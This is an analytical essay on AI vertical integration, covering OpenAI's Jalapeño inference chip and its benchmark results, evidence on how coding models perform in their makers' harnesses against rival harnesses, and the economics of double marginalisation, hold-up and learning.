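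OpenAI can also change the chip. At Hot Chips, an annual chip conference, it said its Jalapeño chip has a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes a second and a rated power of 700 watts. At that bandwidth, the 4-bit model in the worked example could reach about 308 tokens a second for one user.

Based on bandwidth alone, a group of chips should be even faster. Tom's Hardware calculates that 128 Jalapeños could together read a 4-bit, trillion-parameter model more than 2,000 times a second. OpenAI acknowledged that the real system falls far short of this ceiling because processors wait while data moves between its parts. Its engineers tried to shorten the wait by giving each group of processor cores its own slice of memory and adding a dedicated network for the most common exchanges. Each chip can also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second with the others in its rack of 128, and at 200 gigabytes a second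 with a larger group of 2,048.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, the GB200 and the GB300. The tests used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens, answers of about 1,000 tokens and no speculative decoding.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's peak output per kilowatt | Time for a whole request, Jalapeño against Nvidia | Top speed for one user, in tokens a second |
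|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 times Nvidia's | 1.03 s against 1.80 s | 1,459 against 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 times | 1.65 s against 5.99 s | 700 against 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 times | 1.56 s against 5.31 s | 694 against 182 |

OpenAI also published a much larger figure, 104 times the GB300's output per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1. This figure compares the two chips at the GB300's top speed for one user, when an Nvidia system can serve hardly anyone else. The peak figures are a better guide to the cost of serving many people.

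The comparison also depends on the unit. OpenAI divided output by each chip's rated power, and the GB300's rating is twice Jalapeño's. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that the GB300 still produces more per chip package. On OpenAI's figures, the GB300's lead per package is about 20 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 30 percent for Kimi. Power is a reasonable unit for OpenAI, which has more trouble getting electricity than floor space, but a company with spare electricity might care more about output per chip. Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 narrowed to 1.5 times on output per watt and 2.2 times on delay when OpenAI let only the GB300 use speculative decoding.

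The best outside account is SemiAnalysis' *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). Its analysts watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the chip scored on par with Nvidia's on a test of mathematical word problems. But OpenAI supplied the performance numbers, and the analysts had seen no results from AgentX, their benchmark of long, multi-turn conversations. This gap is serious because OpenAI promotes the chip for agents, whose work strains caches and routing in ways that a single question does not.

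SemiAnalysis also considers Nvidia's newer Rubin chips a better comparison than Blackwell. Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño, HBM4, and was starting to reach customers in August. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, Jalapeño without speculative decoding produced more output per megawatt than Rubin with it, but about the same output per dollar. Part of Jalapeño's lead over Blackwell probably comes from the newer memory, which OpenAI buys, rather than from joint design.

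It is also unclear which layers OpenAI designed together. The company's June announcement described a chip informed by its own models and products, yet OpenAI told the Hot Chips audience that it had not co-designed any of the three test models with Jalapeño. Two of those models came from other labs. SemiAnalysis rejects the idea that the chip is specialised for OpenAI's models and calls it a general inference chip. The published results are therefore evidence for designing a chip, its network and its software around language models in general. OpenAI says its internal tests showed a larger advantage on its own frontier models. That would be evidence for fitting the chip to particular models, but OpenAI has given no figures.

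Jalapeño does not appear to be in service yet. In August, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems that year. As of early December, OpenAI does not seem to have announced that any were serving customers. SemiAnalysis expects production to grow gradually through 2027, with most of that year's output coming near the end of the year.

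### AI's part in the nine-month design

OpenAI's nine-month figure covers the time from the first RTL, the code that describes a chip's circuits, to tape-out. According to SemiAnalysis, the whole project took about 16 months, from the start of hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, which it still calls extremely fast.

OpenAI says its own models helped speed up the chip's development by exploring circuit designs and shortening the cycle of changing the design, measuring the effect and checking for errors. Its engineers said they could make major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. They also reported that AI made the matrix arithmetic units 10 percent smaller than a human baseline, leaving room for more computing power on the chip.

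AI also helps program the finished chip. Each new family of models needs its own kernels, and SemiAnalysis reports that some are about 3,000 lines long. Within two months, OpenAI had used Codex to get three open-weight models running well, although none was in the original production plan. For selected parts of GPT-OSS, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than ones written by human experts. The whole model would speed up by less, because those parts account for only some of its running time.

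The smaller circuits and faster kernels can be compared directly with human work. AI's effect on the schedule is harder to judge, because nobody designed the same chip without it. OpenAI also had a lot of money, an experienced partner in Broadcom and no older products to stay compatible with. Faster kernel writing could matter more in the long run, because Nvidia's large software library is less of an advantage if a rival can write its own in weeks.

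### Google's different bet

Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026, with one chip for training, the 8t, and another for inference, the 8i. Each can also do the other's job, but less efficiently. OpenAI buys its training chips and uses one design for all inference. SemiAnalysis attributes the single inference design to the changing mix of prompts and answers, since some specialised chips would sit idle whenever their kind of work was scarce. Nevertheless, Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs gain a lot when processing prompts (prefill) and generating answers (decode) are split between two groups of machines, even if both groups use identical chips.

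Jalapeño's specified memory bandwidth is about 1.8 times that of Google's TPU 8i, but the 8i has more memory. Google has since announced an 8i Max with twice the 8i's bandwidth, which would be slightly more than Jalapeño's. These specifications don't show which system is cheaper to run. Google claims that the 8i delivers up to 80 percent better performance per dollar than its previous TPU, Ironwood, on large mixture-of-experts models that must respond quickly. That claim doesn't compare the 8i with Jalapeño, and Google did not name the models it tested.

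Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed every eighth-generation chip as "coming soon" in mid-November. So neither company's newest inference chip has a public record of serving customers at scale, but older TPUs have run Gemini for years.

### Does one firm have to own the layers?

Much of the joint work described above happens between separate companies. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang run on both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia had tuned its software for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models by the day they were released in 2025, and it contributed to support for them in vLLM. *Delivering 1.5 M TPS Inference on NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025), a repost of Nvidia's announcement, gives a speed of up to 1.5 million tokens a second on one rack. Nvidia and AMD have also published results for other companies' models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

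Owning several layers doesn't guarantee a good fit, either. Huawei makes both the Ascend 910B accelerator and a model called Pangu Pro MoE. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese lab StepFun, calculated decoding costs for several models and concluded that running Pangu on the 910B was "not cost-effective at all". The calculation is theoretical and comes from a competitor, but the reason it gives is plausible. A design that makes training cheap can make decoding expensive, so a company has to decide which cost to reduce. SemiAnalysis says that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer than OpenAI, without success.

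Ownership gives chip designers early, private knowledge of a vendor's future models. A chip takes far longer to develop than software, so its designers have to guess what models will need when it arrives. OpenAI's chip team could see the company's plans for future models, and Google designed its new TPUs with its own AI lab, Google DeepMind. An outside supplier could get the same information under a confidentiality agreement, but a vendor might hesitate to share it with a company that also supplies its rivals.

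Even with that knowledge, the guess can be wrong. For years, chip researchers tried to speed up attention because reading the cache was slow. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* found that the compressed attention used in DeepSeek's models does over a hundred times more arithmetic for each byte it reads than traditional attention does. Ordinary GPUs handle that well, so a chip built to fix the old problem would have lost much of its purpose. DeepSeek then changed its attention design in both V4 and V4.1-Flash.

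This is a good argument for general chips, and both companies have partly allowed for it. Google kept its two designs flexible enough to run each other's workloads, and OpenAI made Jalapeño efficient on small as well as large calculations, so it depends less on the exact shape of a model. Older hardware may also stay useful because of customers' needs. TechInsights points out that businesses build their software around a particular model and want it to stay available for a long time. A vendor could leave those models on the chips they suit and run its new ones on other chips.

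## Does a model work better inside its maker's own software?

Lambert and Thompson argued that integration makes agents better as well as cheaper, because the vendor's model and harness fit each other. This argument combines three claims. The first, that the harness affects how well a model works, has strong evidence. The second, that the maker's own harness is the best one, is false as a general rule. The third is that vendors gain their advantage by training the model and harness together. Experiments on small models show that training can tie a model to a harness, but published comparisons of leading commercial models don't isolate that effect.

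### How training ties a model to a harness

Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times inside a harness, automatic tests grade each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. These include choices about programming and choices about how to use the harness, such as which tool to call, how to format an edit and when to stop.

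Codex and Claude Code edit files in different ways. Suppose the checkout bug needs a timeout raised from 5 seconds to 30. In Codex, the model calls a tool named apply_patch with a patch that names the file, quotes a few unchanged lines to mark the place, and puts a minus sign before the line to remove and a plus sign before the line to add. In Claude Code, the model gives the exact old text and the new text, and the tool replaces one with the other. Both methods work, but a model that has practised only one is more likely to get the other wrong, such as by leaving out a marker or copying the spacing incorrectly. It then needs another turn to fix the call.

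The blogger dangquan1402, in *Harnesses Aren't Portable*, says OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex specifically to write these patches. Osmani (2026), in *Agent Harness Engineering*, argues that a truly general model would do equally well with either edit format, and calls sensitivity to the format a form of overfitting. Memory conventions differ too. Claude Code loads a project's standing instructions from CLAUDE.md, while Codex loads them from AGENTS.md.

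In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. They ran it in four harnesses on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, then trained a separate copy in each harness on 293 other tasks.

| Harness | Solved before training | Solved after training in that harness |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
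| Qwen Code (the maker's own) | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Before the study's training, the model solved nine times as many tasks in its maker's harness as in Codex. Training in Codex closed most of that gap, and Xu and colleagues think unfamiliar tool formats probably caused it. But the best result came from Pi, a harness the model's maker didn't build. The researchers tested each trained copy only in the harness it had trained in, so the results don't show whether training in one harness makes a model worse in others.

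Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained models to do simulated household chores and then changed the tools, for example by making the command "Go" one option inside a larger tool. Models trained with only brief tool descriptions did drastically worse after the change. Models trained with fuller guidance adapted better, and adding that guidance only after training helped less. A developer that controls both the model and the harness can therefore gain by designing the harness before training the model.

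Developers can also try to make a model less dependent on one harness by training it in many, and Moonshot varied the harness when it trained Kimi K3. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model with 8 billion parameters in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. Training across four harnesses raised the model's average score by less than one percentage point, while its scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by about seven points. The model solved fewer than one task in ten in every harness, so the result is a poor guide to what a much stronger model would learn.

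### What the harness does to the bill

Agents resend the whole conversation at every step, so most of their tokens are input. The investor Tunguz puts input at 86 to 98 percent of the tokens for five models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors.

Prompt caching avoids most of this repeated work. The server keeps the KV cache from the previous step and reuses it up to the first token that differs in the new prompt. It has to recompute everything after that token, so a harness that writes the current time in the first line loses nearly all the savings. A harness saves money if it keeps its instructions and tool list fixed at the top and adds new material at the end.

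For example, an agent might start with a 20,000-token prompt and add 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps. It would submit about 2.2 million input tokens in total, of which 69,000 would be new. If the vendor charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, caching every repeated token would cut the input bill to about an eighth. Tunguz cites a study of 500 long agent sessions in which caching cut costs by 41 to 80 percent.

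A vendor that owns both the harness and the servers can design them around the cache. Claude Code reuses about 96 percent of its input, according to Tunguz, partly by sharing the stored system prompt among users on the same version. But outside harnesses can match that rate. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor* (Compagna, 2026), a test by the code-security company Endor Labs, measured reuse of 97 to 98 percent for the same Claude model in both Cursor and Claude Code.

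The number of turns also matters, because the model rereads the growing conversation on each one. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports a test in which Endor Labs ran two models in Claude Code on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 made 75 tool calls per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 made 42. Opus 5 also read four times as many cached tokens, and its run cost $1,116, compared with $672 for Fable 5.1.

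The same model can need more calls in one harness than in another. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran GPT-6 Astra on hard command-line tasks in Pi and in DeepSeek's harness. Pi called the model 2,560 times, while DeepSeek's harness called it 11,879 times. Each task cost $4.66 in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, and the model solved more tasks in Pi.

### Makers' harnesses against plain ones

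The evaluation organisation METR found no clear benefit from the makers' harnesses. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes about half the time. It usually runs models in its own general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, while Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

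In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's harness, Triframe. It estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, which suggests Triframe may work better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

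METR cautioned that its adaptations of the two products were "rough around the edges" and that it had tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version specialised for Codex. The test therefore left out the pairing in which joint training should help most. METR doubted that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller gain could be valuable. A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the result, because giving Claude Code four times its original token budget barely changed it.

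The tasks also ran without a human, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although no user was there to reply. METR's result is therefore better evidence about unattended work than about programmers' daily use of these tools.

CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, gave a very different result. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent (35 of 45 tasks) in Claude Code and 42 percent (19 tasks) in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's standard harness, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the team that runs the benchmark's leaderboard. The team later raised the Claude Code score to 95 percent by correcting grading errors, but the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent,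 so 78 against 42 is the fairer comparison. The leaderboard lists one run with each harness.

The gap did not hold for every Claude model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51 percent in CORE-Agent and 42 percent in Claude Code.

GPT models have also done better in Codex than in plain harnesses. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Codex's advantage over a bare command line ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5. On the public leaderboard of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5's scores ranged from 33.9 percent in a minimal harness to 49.6 percent in Codex, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). These results are good evidence that harnesses matter, but a plain harness is a weak baseline. A customer choosing a coding agent would more likely compare finished products.

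### Makers' harnesses against their rivals

Endor Labs compared finished products on its benchmark of 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects. Each task asks the agent to write code that was once part of a security fix, without telling it so. In *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex*, Plate (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 87.2 percent of tasks in Cursor and 61.5 percent in OpenAI's Codex. In *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*, Haynes (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 did so for 91.1 percent in Cursor and 87.2 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

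Endor Labs has since revised these scores to remove answers where a model had recalled the published fix from its training data or found it in the workspace. The table gives the revised scores for working code from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Compagna's later tests.

| Model | Maker's harness | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.6% (Codex) | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% (Claude Code) | 84.9% |
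| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% (Claude Code) | 79.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% (Claude Code) | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% (Claude Code) | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% (Claude Code) | 63.1% |

Endor Labs ran each task once per pairing and estimates an uncertainty of at least 2 to 3 points, so the results for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are close to ties. GPT-5.5's gap is far too large to be a tie. Plate examined 30 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed in Codex but that at least one other pairing solved. GPT-5.4 had also failed 16 of them in Codex, which suggests a weakness in the harness. By September, GPT-6 Astra reached 82.1 percent in Codex, so either a better harness or a better model had overcome much of the problem.

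Small details of a harness can change the outcome. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) describes a task in which the model's first draft in Claude Code contained the right security check. Claude Code rejected the draft because the model hadn't read the file it was replacing. When the model wrote the file again, it left out part of the check. In Cursor, the same model kept that part. The comparison is imperfect because Cursor was running a mixture of thinking and non-thinking versions of Fable 5 at the time.

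Sonnet 5 did worse in Cursor mostly because it ran out of time. It timed out on 65 of the 200 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20 in Claude Code, and needed about 45 percent more turns on tasks it finished in both. So a customer can't assume Cursor will suit the next model just because it suited the last one.

Li and colleagues tested the autumn 2026 models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of computer tasks. They ran the models in the makers' harnesses and in four others.

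| Tasks | Claude in Claude Code | Claude in best other harness | GPT in Codex | GPT in best other harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General terminal use (120 tasks) | 68.9 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Professional workflows (99) | 54.3 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 58.5 |
| Hard command-line work (63) | 49.2 | 57.1 | 55.6 | 60.3 |

Each pairing attempted each task only once, and the largest gap, Claude's on command-line work, is five tasks out of 63. The table also puts the makers at a slight disadvantage because it compares their software with the best of four other harnesses, and the best of four scores is more likely to be high by chance. Among all five harnesses, Claude Code ranked first, first and second, while Codex ranked fourth, third and second. Claude Code looks like a safe choice for Claude, but a customer would have lost little by running GPT-6 Astra outside Codex, provided OpenAI allowed it.

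*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on 274 office and software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8 in Codex, 71.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 73.1 in the open-source OpenClaw. On 26 tasks involving images or other media, the same model did best in Codex, by a narrow margin. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, in which proprietary models did best in their makers' harnesses. The answer evidently depends on the tasks and the version of each product.

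### Is joint training the reason?

Joint training is only one possible explanation when a model does better in its maker's harness. The CORE-Bench team said it was unsure of the cause. It suggested that Anthropic might have tuned its 4.5 models to Claude Code, but also that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, might hold back stronger ones. Sonnet 4, from an earlier generation, also gained 13 points in Claude Code, so any tuning specific to the 4.5 models can't explain the whole pattern.

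A model can also work well in a harness it wasn't trained in. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 did best on all three sets of tasks when it ran in a coding agent that the researchers had built from an open framework, openJiuwen. Moonshot is very unlikely to have trained Kimi in it. Kimi probably did better there because of how the harness handled mistakes. In one task, Kimi started an image editor in a way that left it waiting indefinitely for input. Pi had no default time limit on commands, so the run hung until the task's deadline. openJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported the timeout, and Kimi then diagnosed the fault and passed. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi and did well there.

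Developers can also fit the harness to a finished model. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes agents that do this without human engineers or a stronger model. They study their own failures, propose changes to their harness, and keep only the changes that pass further tests. An outside company with access to a model's API could do similar work, though it would have to repeat some of it whenever it changed models.

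*HarnessDev* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) found limits to automating harness development. The researchers asked six models to build complete harnesses from a minimal starting kit, then tested the results on 2,207 tasks. The generated harnesses matched or beat the human-built ones chosen for comparison on writing and on machine-learning experiments, but were well behind on coding and search. Vaughan's blog post about the study, also titled *HarnessDev*, gives the best generated harness 69.3 percent on the coding tasks, against 80.0 percent for the human-built one. When the models revised their harnesses, scores rose by 8.8 points on the tasks they could learn from but only 2.7 points on new ones.

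The harnesses also worked poorly with other models. Vaughan reports that harnesses written by Claude Opus 4.8 lost 36.3 points on coding when Gemini 3.1 Pro ran them. Some had step limits and rules for cutting text that suited only one model. Part of the loss may reflect Gemini's own coding ability, because the swap changed the model as well as its fit with the harness. The study changed no weights, so any fit between harness and model came from engineering rather than joint training.

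A vendor could isolate the effect of joint training by training one copy of a model in the vendor's own harness and another copy in many harnesses, then running both in several harnesses. Outsiders cannot retrain the full weights of GPT or Claude, so only OpenAI and Anthropic could run this experiment on their respective models.

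## Why own the layers instead of buying them?

Designing the layers together can make an AI system cheaper to run, but separate companies can do much of that work under contract, so these savings alone don't explain why a vendor would want to own a layer. Economists have long asked the same question about other industries, and the oldest answer with a formal model concerns profit margins.

### Two margins on one product

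Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that two monopolies in a row can charge customers more than a single monopoly would. Suppose one chipmaker is the only source of accelerators, and one AI vendor is the only seller of a service that runs on them. Each unit of the service needs one unit of computing, which costs the chipmaker 20 to supply. The vendor's only cost is what it pays the chipmaker. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price of the service and Q is the number of units sold.

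If the chipmaker charges w per unit, the vendor earns (100 − Q − w)Q and does best by selling Q = (100 − w)/2. The chipmaker anticipates this and picks the w that maximises (w − 20)(100 − w)/2, which is 60. The vendor then sells 20 units at a price of 80. A firm that owned both businesses would count only the real cost of 20 per unit and would sell 40 units at 60.

| | Separate firms | One firm |
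|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | 80 | 60 |
| Units sold | 20 | 40 |
| Profit | 1,200 (chipmaker 800, vendor 400) | 1,600 |
| Consumer surplus | 200 | 800 |

When the separate vendor raises its price, it loses its own margin of 20 on each lost sale but ignores the 40 that the chipmaker also loses. Merging the two firms removes this problem, which economists call double marginalisation, so both the firms and their customers gain. The customers' gain is an increase in consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay.

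The firms can solve this problem without merging. The chipmaker could sell computing at its cost of 20 and charge a fixed fee for access. The vendor would then choose the integrated price of 60 and earn 1,600 before the fee. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 would leave both firms at least as well off as before. A contract for 40 units at a total price between 1,600 and 2,000 would also work, because a vendor that has already paid for 40 units has no reason to hold any back. Anthropic's cloud contracts, which have minimum payments, partly resemble this. Such contracts are risky for the buyer, who must commit the money before knowing demand.

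Competition in either layer also removes the extra margin. If several chipmakers undercut each other until computing costs 20, the vendor charges 60 without owning a chip. If vendors compete away their margins instead, the chipmaker charges 60 and they pass that price on. Customers still pay a monopoly price in both cases, but it includes only one monopoly margin. The argument for integration is therefore strongest when both layers lack competition and the firms can't agree on a better contract.

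### The margin that chip buyers want back

Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, so it kept about 56 cents of each dollar as profit. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8 percent. On average, customers paid about four times that direct cost, compared with the three times cost that the chipmaker in the worked example charges.

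A buyer that designs its own chip won't save all of this. It has to pay for designers and software, and it still pays Broadcom, the chip factory and the memory makers, whose prices include their own margins. Suppose a vendor spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia hardware that cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to supply. If the vendor's own chips cost twice as much to make as Nvidia's, it would save $5 billion a year before paying its design team. A company that spends $200 million would save $100 million, which might not cover the team, so only very large buyers try it.

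Even for them, the saving is uncertain, since SemiAnalysis put Jalapeño's output per dollar about level with that of Nvidia's Rubin chips. A vendor can still gain from a chip that only matches Nvidia's, because a credible alternative helps it bargain. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A dip of that size could have many causes, so it is weak evidence that customers' own chips are pushing prices down.

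It is also unclear how much of the gain would reach the public. In the worked example, customers benefit because two margins become one, but AI vendors compete, and their margins may be small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing Bloomberg, puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 11 percent in the third quarter. That figure understates the markup on each token because it subtracts research costs that don't grow with sales. But if the markup is small, a vendor that makes its own chip mostly moves profit from Nvidia to itself, and customers gain only to the extent that competition makes the vendor pass on the savings.

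AI vendors can also give up part of their revenue when they sell through another company. Anthropic made 47 percent of its 2025 revenue through Amazon's and Google's clouds and paid them about 16 cents of each dollar from those sales, or about $351 million in total, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of Reuters' reporting on the prospectus. Anthropic avoids these fees when it sells directly, but it would then have to find those customers itself. It told investors that the clouds' sales networks give it a reach that would be hard for any one company to copy.

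### A place in the queue

Cost matters less when a company can't get enough chips at any price. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Stratechery that it was "brutally difficult" to get enough infrastructure to meet demand (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). The next year he told Stratechery that far more customers were asking for extra capacity at any price than were arguing about the price. He also told the venture capital firm a16z that OpenAI almost always gave scarce GPUs to research before products (*Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*).

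Suppliers often respond to a shortage by making customers wait or serving favoured ones first, rather than raising the price until everyone willing to pay it can buy. This rationing can give customers a reason to integrate that the shortage alone would not. The economist Dennis Carlton showed in 1979 that firms facing rationing may want to produce enough of an input for the demand they are confident of and buy the rest from others. A vendor that designs an inference chip for its steady daily traffic and keeps renting GPUs is in roughly this position.

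However, designing a chip doesn't create any factory space. When OpenAI added AMD as a supplier in October 2025, Ben Thompson of Stratechery pointed out that AMD and Nvidia both depend on TSMC. Altman replied that he would like TSMC to "just build more capacity". TSMC also makes Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, so that chip competes for the same capacity. Nvidia is also reserving more of its suppliers' output, and its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, secwatch.observer reports. A vendor with its own design has another way to get scarce manufacturing capacity, but it may have to outbid Nvidia for it.

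Most AI companies have instead secured capacity through contracts, which carry their own risk. Kahn points out that Anthropic's payments for computing are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. 龙 reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of its 2025 revenue, and that most of its large customers had no long-term contract. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, more than the $70.7 billion of obligations due within a year, but its commitments run for many years after that. Owning data centres wouldn't remove this risk, because Anthropic would also lose money on its own buildings if they sat empty.

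### Investments that only one partner can use

Contracts become less attractive when a company has to spend money on something that is useful with only one partner. Suppose an AI lab can spend $100 million rewriting its software for a supplier's chip, which would save it $150 million, but only on that chip. Once the lab has spent the money, the supplier can raise its prices by almost $150 million before the lab would do better to leave. If the two sides agree to split the $150 million equally, the lab gets back $75 million for its $100 million. A lab that expects this won't do the work, even though it would have created $50 million of net value.

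Economists use the term "hold-up" for the risk that a supplier will exploit a customer's dependence on it. Oliver Williamson argued that companies bring an activity in-house when it needs specialised investments that contracts can't protect. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained in 1986 that no contract can cover every situation, and that the owner of an asset gets to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A chip contract signed today can't specify what a model will need in three years, because nobody knows. An AI lab that owns the chip design can change it without asking a supplier's permission or paying for a concession.

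Grossman and Hart's theory also gives a reason not to integrate. When one party gains control, the other loses bargaining power, so it keeps less of the reward for its effort. SpaceX gained the right to decide what Cursor builds when it bought the company, but Cursor's engineers may now have less reason to develop ideas that SpaceX could reject. Under this theory, ownership should go to the party whose investment matters more, and in AI that party may differ from layer to layer.

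Anthropic's prospectus describes conditions in which hold-up could happen. Amazon and Google, two of its main suppliers of computing, can see its prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warned that this could affect how they allocate computing and how hard they promote its products, 龙 reports. The warning doesn't show that either company has done so. Anthropic protects itself mainly by running Claude on several makes of chip, so that no supplier can assume Anthropic is unable to switch. This takes engineering time, but it reduces the risk of hold-up without requiring Anthropic to own a factory or a cloud.

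Designing its own chip doesn't free OpenAI from hold-up either. *算力争夺战升级* (许, in Chinese) reports that OpenAI and Broadcom plan a second generation for 2028 and a new one each year after that. This schedule makes it harder for OpenAI to replace Broadcom, which knows the design and how to turn it into silicon. It also gives Broadcom a reason to treat OpenAI well, since a dispute would put years of orders at risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, predicted that every maker of frontier models would eventually have its own accelerator. He may be right, but Broadcom has a financial interest in that outcome because it makes money when AI companies develop their own chips.

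### Selling finished work

A vendor that sells access to a model usually charges by the token, so it can lose revenue when the model becomes more efficient. Suppose a coding task takes a million tokens, which cost the customer $10. If a better model does the task with 400,000 tokens at the same price per token, the vendor's revenue falls to $4. A vendor that charges $10 for the finished task still receives $10, at least until a competitor charges less.

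Altman told Stratechery that token prices don't make sense in the long run. His example was GPT-5.5, which cost much more per token than GPT-5.4 but needed far fewer tokens for the same answer, mostly because of the model and only slightly because of the harness. He said customers want a piece of work done and don't care whether it takes a large model a few tokens or a small model many. A vendor whose model needs fewer tokens can charge more for each one, as OpenAI did, so it doesn't strictly need to sell a product. But selling finished work makes vendors harder to compare, because customers have to judge how well each one does the job instead of just comparing token prices.

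David Teece made a more general version of this argument in 1986, when he wrote that if competitors can copy an invention, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as a brand, a distribution network or a service operation. For a model developer whose rivals have similarly capable models, ChatGPT or Claude Code could be one of those things. Altman wants ChatGPT, Codex and the API to feel like one AI service with the same knowledge of the user everywhere. Such a service might keep customers even when another company's model is slightly better. But Altman didn't give separate margins for OpenAI's products and its API, so the interview doesn't establish that products earn more.

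A developer that owns the product also sees how people use it. This can be a stronger reason to integrate than the "flywheel" OpenAI described when it announced Jalapeño, in which better infrastructure leads to better models, more customers and more revenue to reinvest, because any profitable company can reinvest revenue. But it is stronger only if outsiders can't learn the same things or the company can't use what it learns with somebody else's model.

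### When learning makes integration worthwhile

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off. An established developer licenses an AI model to a deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant. The deployer works to adapt the AI model, and better adaptation attracts more use. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing AI model at a low fee.

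A deployer that has worked with the established model can adapt it more cheaply next time. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this learning k. When k is high, the deployer has a good reason to stay, because most of what it has learned would be useless with another model. The developer also chooses how much tooling and technical information to publish. Publishing more makes its own model easier to adapt now, but also makes the competing model easier to adapt later.

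If the developer and the deployer merge, the licence fee between them disappears. This is the same gain from removing a double margin, and it leads the merged firm to invest more in adaptation. But in the main version of the model, the merged firm must use its own AI model in both periods, even if the competing one would be cheaper to adapt.

Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with one set of parameters, for which their formulas give the following outcomes with no learning and with fairly strong learning. Quality refers to the finished application, and welfare is all the firms' profits plus consumer surplus.

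| | No learning (k = 0): separate | No learning: merged | Strong learning (k = 0.25): separate | Strong learning: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, first period | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Quality, second period | 14.1 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| Consumer surplus | 103.8 | 39.1 | 95.9 | 147.8 |
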